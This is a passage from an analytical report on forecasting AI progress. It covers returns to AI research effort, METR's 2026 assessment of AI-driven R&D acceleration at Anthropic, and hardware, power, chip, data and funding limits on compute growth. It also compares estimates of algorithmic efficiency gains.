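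| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 3,000 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 5 months |

In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2. This range covers outcomes from an explosion within months to a process that dies out almost at once. Estimates come from fields such as image recognition, where the numbers of researchers and computers both multiplied over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers alone contributed.

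Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and fixed hardware limits how much they have. In a simple Cobb-Douglas model, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Doubling the AI workforce then raises output only 1.4-fold, and *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Published estimates of *r* differ in how far they already account for limited compute.

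Todd's spring 2026 essay applied similar reasoning to the speed-up researchers were reporting. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd estimated would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff believed researchers were four times as productive, but the company expected even that to less than double the pace of progress.

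Better algorithms may relieve the compute shortage, because they also reduce the compute that experiments need. A discovery that halves the compute needed for training lets a laboratory run twice as many tests at the same level of performance. But this is little help if an idea has to be tested at full scale, since full-scale runs use up the chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem using data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that labour could easily replace compute when they measured research compute directly, but could hardly replace it when they measured how many near-frontier experiments that compute could run. They could not tell from their data which measure is right.

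Training also takes time, and a better algorithm does not make automated researchers more capable until someone trains a new model with it. The AI Futures group added this delay to its model in August 2026 and found that it made a very fast takeoff less likely. Like the factory stage in a chip-based explosion, training is a step that faster thinking cannot shorten much.

### The laboratories' reports of 2026

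In 2026, AI companies began to report how much of their own research AI was doing, which provided direct evidence for the argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their value.

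Anthropic also shared a graph showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated these data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might approach full automation by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues had suggested that people who expect AGI much later should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. This measure is flawed because the share of tasks AI leads can rise quickly while the few tasks left to people still limit how fast research proceeds.

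METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measured whether progress had sped up. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their published case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

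*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks. Outsiders cannot check the 80% judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

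Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of overall progress would mean for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation runs backwards through the same relationships that Todd used:

1. Training compute grew no faster than before, so better software has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimated that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues' growth rates give 3.2.
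2. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's guess for late 2026 was about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The match with Cotra's result is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and her result is sensitive to the share of research output attributed to compute in the second step. If that share were two thirds instead of half, labour would have had to speed up 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

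The assessment surprised most of the forecasters, though not Mowshowitz. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures group took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, because 80% of the extra 0.9 adds about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of this speed-up by November.

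The group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July to September 2027 |
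| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating employees' reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

All four depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would shift them all in the same direction. The earliest date is the least reliable because it comes from the small share of runs that fit one uncertain estimate. When the group also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs gave later dates. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI still supplied 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, much closer to what Greenblatt had expected.

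Davidson (2026) drew a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, which separated when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating on fixed compute. He now expected automation considerably sooner, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his mind less about whether progress would keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the view that compute limits progress so tightly that extra researchers are useless. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, especially if some algorithms only show their benefits in larger training runs than fixed hardware allows.

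He thought an explosion "could go either way". Without one, he expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If effective compute was already growing tenfold a year, this speed-up would let it cross the 10,000-fold gap in his 2023 model in 16 to 24 months instead of four years.

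## Whether compute can keep growing

On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth in effective compute comes from cheaper hardware and larger budgets. If growth from these sources slows, the forecast dates move later unless better software makes up the difference. Chipmakers already lost one major source of hardware progress when Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s.

### The end of Dennard scaling

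Dennard scaling required engineers to lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. A little current leaks through even below the threshold, and at room temperature the leak grows at least tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold by 60 millivolts. The leak was negligible when thresholds were high, but by the early 2000s it used a substantial share of a processor's power, and chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much below one volt.

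A standard formula shows what this did to the heat that a chip produces by switching:

**heat per unit of area ∝ transistors per unit of area × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate**

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area, and each has 1.4 times less capacitance, which is the charge it needs per volt. Under Dennard's rule, the voltage also fell by a factor of 1.4 while the clock ran 1.4 times faster, so the heat from that area stayed the same. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and faster clock double the heat. Without the faster clock, the heat still rises 1.4-fold.

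Chipmakers therefore almost stopped raising clock rates. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors of the 2020s run at about 6 GHz. If clock rates had doubled every two years over that period, they would have risen more than a thousandfold. House's prediction that chip performance would double every 18 months assumed that transistors would keep getting faster, so it no longer had a basis, though many forecasters kept using it.

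Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. This only helps with work that divides into independent parts. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of those multiplications at once, so AI suffered less from the shift to more processors than most software.

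Specialised AI chips gain further performance by leaving out circuitry that general-purpose processors need and by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times before reaching a single bit.

Moore's law has weakened but not ended. Nvidia's main AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020, 80 billion in 2022 and 208 billion in 2024, an average of almost exactly one doubling every two years. But Nvidia kept up that pace by joining two pieces of silicon in the 2024 chip, each about as large as a standard chip-printing machine can make. The number of transistors per piece took about four years to double.

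Price-performance has held up better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, including twenty years without Dennard scaling.

### From one chip to millions

Even if individual chips reach a limit, a company can increase its total compute by buying more of them. It then needs enough electricity, chip production, training data, fast connections between the chips, and money. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of these factors, except money, would allow by the end of the decade.

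Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had reached 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of that growth would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible.

| Constraint | Expected supply for one run by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
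| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The ranges are wide, and the low ends of those for power, chips and data are below the target. Epoch AI largely left willingness to pay out of its analysis, so it forecast what developers could do if they wanted to.

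So far the trend has continued. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would have reached 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the statistics website Our World in Data. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, so the true record may be higher. Going from 9.4 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ would take another 210-fold increase, which would come in mid-2030 if compute grows fourfold a year and in 2032 if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

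### Power

Epoch AI estimated the electricity for the 2030 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, and the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

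To estimate the supply, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have a capacity of 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 of them. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needed. No single site was likely to supply that much, so the company would probably have to spread the run over several.

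This estimate deliberately assumed that nobody would build faster than utilities and analysts already expected. Construction has since sped up a great deal. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast over 40 gigawatts of new capacity that year, while a sceptical investor guessed 25. SemiAnalysis sells this data and benefits from excitement about the market, but even 25 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in one year would be almost as much as the total Epoch AI had expected US AI data centres to have by 2030.

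Power can still delay particular projects. New transmission lines in the US take about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection to the grid. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a data centre with its own plant can avoid some of the wait. Epoch AI expected power to add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, which a company that can buy the chips can probably afford.

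### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory can get about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. In 2024, production was limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and by advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Suppliers had sold nearly all of their memory output until 2026. Making the processors themselves was not the constraint, since the two million H100s expected that year would take only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

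Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within this range.

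That is much slower than in 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold. But 2023 was a poor guide to long-run growth, because buyers were rushing to get the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its next chip, Rubin.

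The present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is enough for the 2030 forecast. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total would pass 100 million in late 2027 at that rate, and by the end of 2029 even if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year. It is harder to say how much of this supply a single company can gather for one training run.

The size of the largest data centre gives a partial answer. Colossus 1, the xAI site in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By the end of May 2026 the largest data centre, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, though errors in the data could put the annual rate between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in November 2026. It was due to reach about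 1.1 million H100-equivalents, an eighteenth of what the 2030 run needs.

The largest data centre will probably not have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each are due around the end of that year, which would bring the record back near its trend. If the record then kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 20 million in mid-2029. The 2027 dates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and delays are more likely than early completion. Developers can also link several sites for one training run, so a run can use more compute than the largest data centre has.

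### Data and communication delay

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, over 30 times as much as the largest known training set of 2024. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2030 run would need roughly 800 trillion tokens. Images and video might triple the supply, but nobody knew how much they would help a model learn to reason, so the estimate of how large a training run the data could support spans more than three orders of magnitude.

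Models can also produce training data. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them all and keep those that pass the tests. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Making up for a data shortage this way takes extra compute. Epoch AI calculated that generating a whole training set might double the cost of a run. It left such data out of its forecast because the evidence was mixed. Two years later, Genewein and colleagues thought that practice in simulations and the real world might solve the data shortage fairly smoothly.

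Communication delay is a more distant limit. A model learns in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Within a step, the data passes through the network's layers one at a time. Chips have to exchange results at every layer, which takes at least 110 microseconds, and adding more chips does not shorten this delay.

Epoch AI calculated that delays inside a single server would limit a nine-month training run to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A run of that size could train a model with 700 trillion parameters on 14 quadrillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per step, it would take about 230 million steps, leaving a tenth of a second for each. Delays between servers lower the limit, perhaps to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 15 times the size of the 2030 run.

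Spreading a training run across the US makes little difference. If fibre-optic cables linked the data centres in an 11,000-kilometre loop, synchronising them after each step would take 110 milliseconds, but a 300-day run could still reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Money

Money now looks like the tightest limit on compute growth after 2030, and perhaps before. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the same price per gigawatt, the 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity for the 2030 run would cost about $190 billion.

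Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's computing budget was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold.

The industry as a whole cannot grow that fast for long. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more every year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $13 trillion a year in five years, more than a tenth of today's world economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that five of the largest investors, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course to invest more than their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow or use up savings.

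Whether lenders will fund more compute depends on what AI can do. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an investor who expected AI to replace much of their labour would consider several trillion dollars a reasonable investment. If progress disappoints, a lack of funding will probably limit growth long before a lack of electricity does. Forecasters who use compute in the 2030s to predict AI's success are therefore partly assuming the success they want to predict.

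The leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would become 100% in three years. Their growth has to slow towards the industry's rate before then.

Training also competes with paying customers for the same chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Newer chips relieve this somewhat, because they have improved more at running models than in FLOP/s. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

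Epoch AI still considered continued scaling likely in its 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The 2026 figures support that view for the next few years, but they give much less reason to expect fourfold or fivefold annual growth in training compute through the 2030s.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. They started from two trends at OpenAI. Since 2019, the time horizon of its models and the compute it used for training and experiments had both grown roughly exponentially, at almost the same rate.

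Their model connects the two trends in four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E. The rate of improvement is **dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**. The constant λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find.
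3. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate.
4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then C and E grow at the same rate.

Putting these together gives:

**growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, s must have been constant. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. In this model, compute lengthens the horizon both by allowing larger training runs and by making possible the experiments that improve the algorithms.

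Two straight lines are weak evidence of cause and effect, since many things at OpenAI grew exponentially in those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to test whether s is constant. Each is a family of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in their horizons, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The test covers only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off in the largest models.

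The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If growth falls to a third of its former rate, a milestone that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was three years away arrives six years late. If s also declines as models get larger, as the results for the two families tentatively suggest, the delays increase further. A one-week horizon would then come seven years late instead of two.

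The main weakness is the second step, which treats experimental compute as the only thing that improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Under it, even a million automated researchers would not improve algorithms any faster. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, and halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%.

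The record since 2024 also fits the model badly. Time horizons have been doubling about twice as fast as before, but compute's growth rate has not doubled by any of Epoch AI's measures. The shift to reinforcement learning may have caused a temporary jump, or AI may already be contributing to AI research. Time horizons and compute might still grow in proportion again over a longer period, but a forecaster who relied on that relationship would have missed the acceleration.

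If the assumption is false and AI replaces the human researchers, the workforce grows with both the company's compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. The ratio λ/β plays the same role here as *r*, the return to research effort. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of 0.95 for this ratio and about two thirds for labour's share of research. With those values, full automation makes time horizons grow about 1.9 times as fast for any given growth in compute. Their growth remains proportional to growth in compute, so a hardware slowdown would still delay all later gains.

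If the ratio is above 1.5, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. The long delays then disappear, and a hardware slowdown matters only if it comes before AI can do the research. The slowdown begins around 2028 in OpenAI's projection, but AI takes over research in 2027 in several of the forecasts from late 2026. If those forecasts and the higher ratio are both right, compute limits would come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

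## How much of recent progress came from hardware

How much a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress depends on how much of the recent progress came from compute. Researchers agree that larger training runs and better algorithms both contributed, but not on the proportions, and some evidence suggests that the credit can't be divided in a single correct way.

### Fitting performance against compute and date

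The usual method is to collect results from many models and fit a formula of roughly this kind:

**score = k × log₁₀(training compute) + m × years + constant**

Here k is the number of points that ten times as much compute adds, and m is the number of points that a year of better methods adds when compute stays the same. The two together show how much less compute a later model needs for the same score:

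**yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency = 10^(m/k)**

If k is 10 and m is 5, a year of better methods has the same effect as a 3.2-fold increase, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

Training compute has grown over time, which makes k and m hard to estimate separately. If every model sat exactly on the same compute trend, it would be impossible. The method works only because developers keep training small models as well as large ones, so some recent models use no more compute than much older ones.

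In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a version of this method to more than 200 measurements of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for a little more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, usually rounded to 3. Training compute grew faster over the same period and contributed more to the improvement.

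*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure, a halving time of 8 months, with two others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated about threefold a year, or 7.5 months, by measuring how fast the price of running open models at a given benchmark score fell and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Ho's team measured the compute needed for training, Gundlach's team measured the price of running finished models, and Amodei was guessing.

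Text prediction also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Benchmarks cover the later stages, but each is informative only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, December 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. It gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's result on a benchmark follows an S-curve that depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty. The leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. After subtracting the part due to more compute, the paper found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year.

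That subtraction rests on k, which the team estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a true k 20% higher than the estimate would lower the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to 3.5-fold, and one 20% lower would raise it to 14-fold. The older estimate of threefold therefore does not clearly conflict with the newer one. Part of the difference may also be real, since the newer data include reinforcement learning and reasoning, which the text-prediction data do not.

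### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to repeat another developer's result falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it took the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median saving across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with more weight on the levels that had better data, was 57-fold, rounded to 60.

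When MIRI's analyst left out Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. One reader had objected that these two models drove the result. Both used a great deal of compute for the ability they had, so the next model to match them would look very efficient without any new discovery. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, which is too large a gain to come from a week of research. The reader withdrew the claim after the analyst's test.

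The same reader's complaint about reliability is harder to answer, because the yearly savings varied far too widely between levels, from twofold to 30,000-fold, when they should be similar. The median is the safer figure, since a few extreme levels hardly affect it. MIRI's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Comparing two Alibaba models gives a similar estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. Some of the saving is offset when the newer model is used, because it writes out long chains of reasoning, which takes more compute. But the two base models were about equally good before this reasoning training, so most of the saving seems to come from better pretraining.

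Catching up is easier than leading because a developer who follows already knows that the result is possible, and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's compute total then leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, while MIRI kept them in. MIRI's approach is the better guide to how quickly an ability spreads to companies with less compute, but it is less useful for estimating how fast the best models would improve if nobody had more compute than today.

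| Estimate | Data | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of open models | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 40 benchmarks, to November 2025 | About 6× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

### Methods that work better at scale

The simple formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a training run of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on Ho's 2024 study, that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the inventions responsible. They removed inventions from small modern models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These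 inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature for less than another tenfold, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token at a time. As training compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster, so its advantage kept growing. Extrapolating to large training runs, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

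The arithmetic behind this is short. If the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^−x and the new one's in proportion to C^−y, where C is training compute, then:

**compute saved by the new method ∝ C^(y/x − 1)**

If x and y are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, but if y is a tenth larger than x, the saving grows 3.2-fold each time training compute rises 100,000-fold. In that case, small models should show much slower progress than large ones. This fits the tests by Patel and Han, who used runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data and better models together gave a saving of about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, assuming the two gains multiply.

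When an algorithm saves more compute at larger scales, it is unclear how much of the resulting progress to credit to hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design and then moves from the smaller scale to the larger, the design appears to contribute a factor of 1.1, and the remaining factor of 3.6 arrives with the extra compute. If the company scales up first, the design appears to contribute the full factor of 4. Both accounts are accurate because the factor of 3.6 required both the design and the compute, and any rule for splitting it between them is a convention.

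The split between hardware and algorithms matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Researchers often estimate *r*, the return to research effort, by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If some of those efficiency gains appeared only because companies later trained on more compute, they would not occur with a fixed stock of chips, and the estimate of *r* is too high.

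Davidson accepts this but expects the correction to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress over short periods in which compute grows little. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

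Even this correction may matter more than Davidson suggests. On a logarithmic scale, it cuts the growth in efficiency by about a quarter, and *r* falls by the same proportion. His central estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, just below the level at which progress accelerates. The example's numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about the real *r*, but the central estimate is close enough to the threshold that the size of the correction needs to be measured. Davidson asked AI companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

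### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

The companies published their pretraining losses in late 2026. According to the two rates Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

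The 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to C^−0.05, can roughly convert these rates into growth in effective compute. At the old rate, loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.878 in a year, which takes 1.6 times as much effective compute. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.85 to 0.694, which takes about 60 times as much. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the right exponent for OpenAI's test data may be quite different. But 1.6-fold is far below the roughly elevenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimated, which suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had almost stopped improving.

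Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also concluded from the graph that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The two models came out almost three years apart but had similar losses. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The steep part of the curve may therefore be a recovery from earlier trouble at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the company was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used compute it already owned. Some of the drop in loss would then come from hardware,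 and the pace would not last. gw does not claim to have proved this, only that other explanations have to do better. Loss had not stopped falling by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI measured the losses on only a small set of test data, taken from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that these losses may mislead because recent models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this.

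*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three sets of results agreed closely. This makes it less likely that using code distorted the curve, although none of the tests involved OpenAI's closed models.

### Loss and ability

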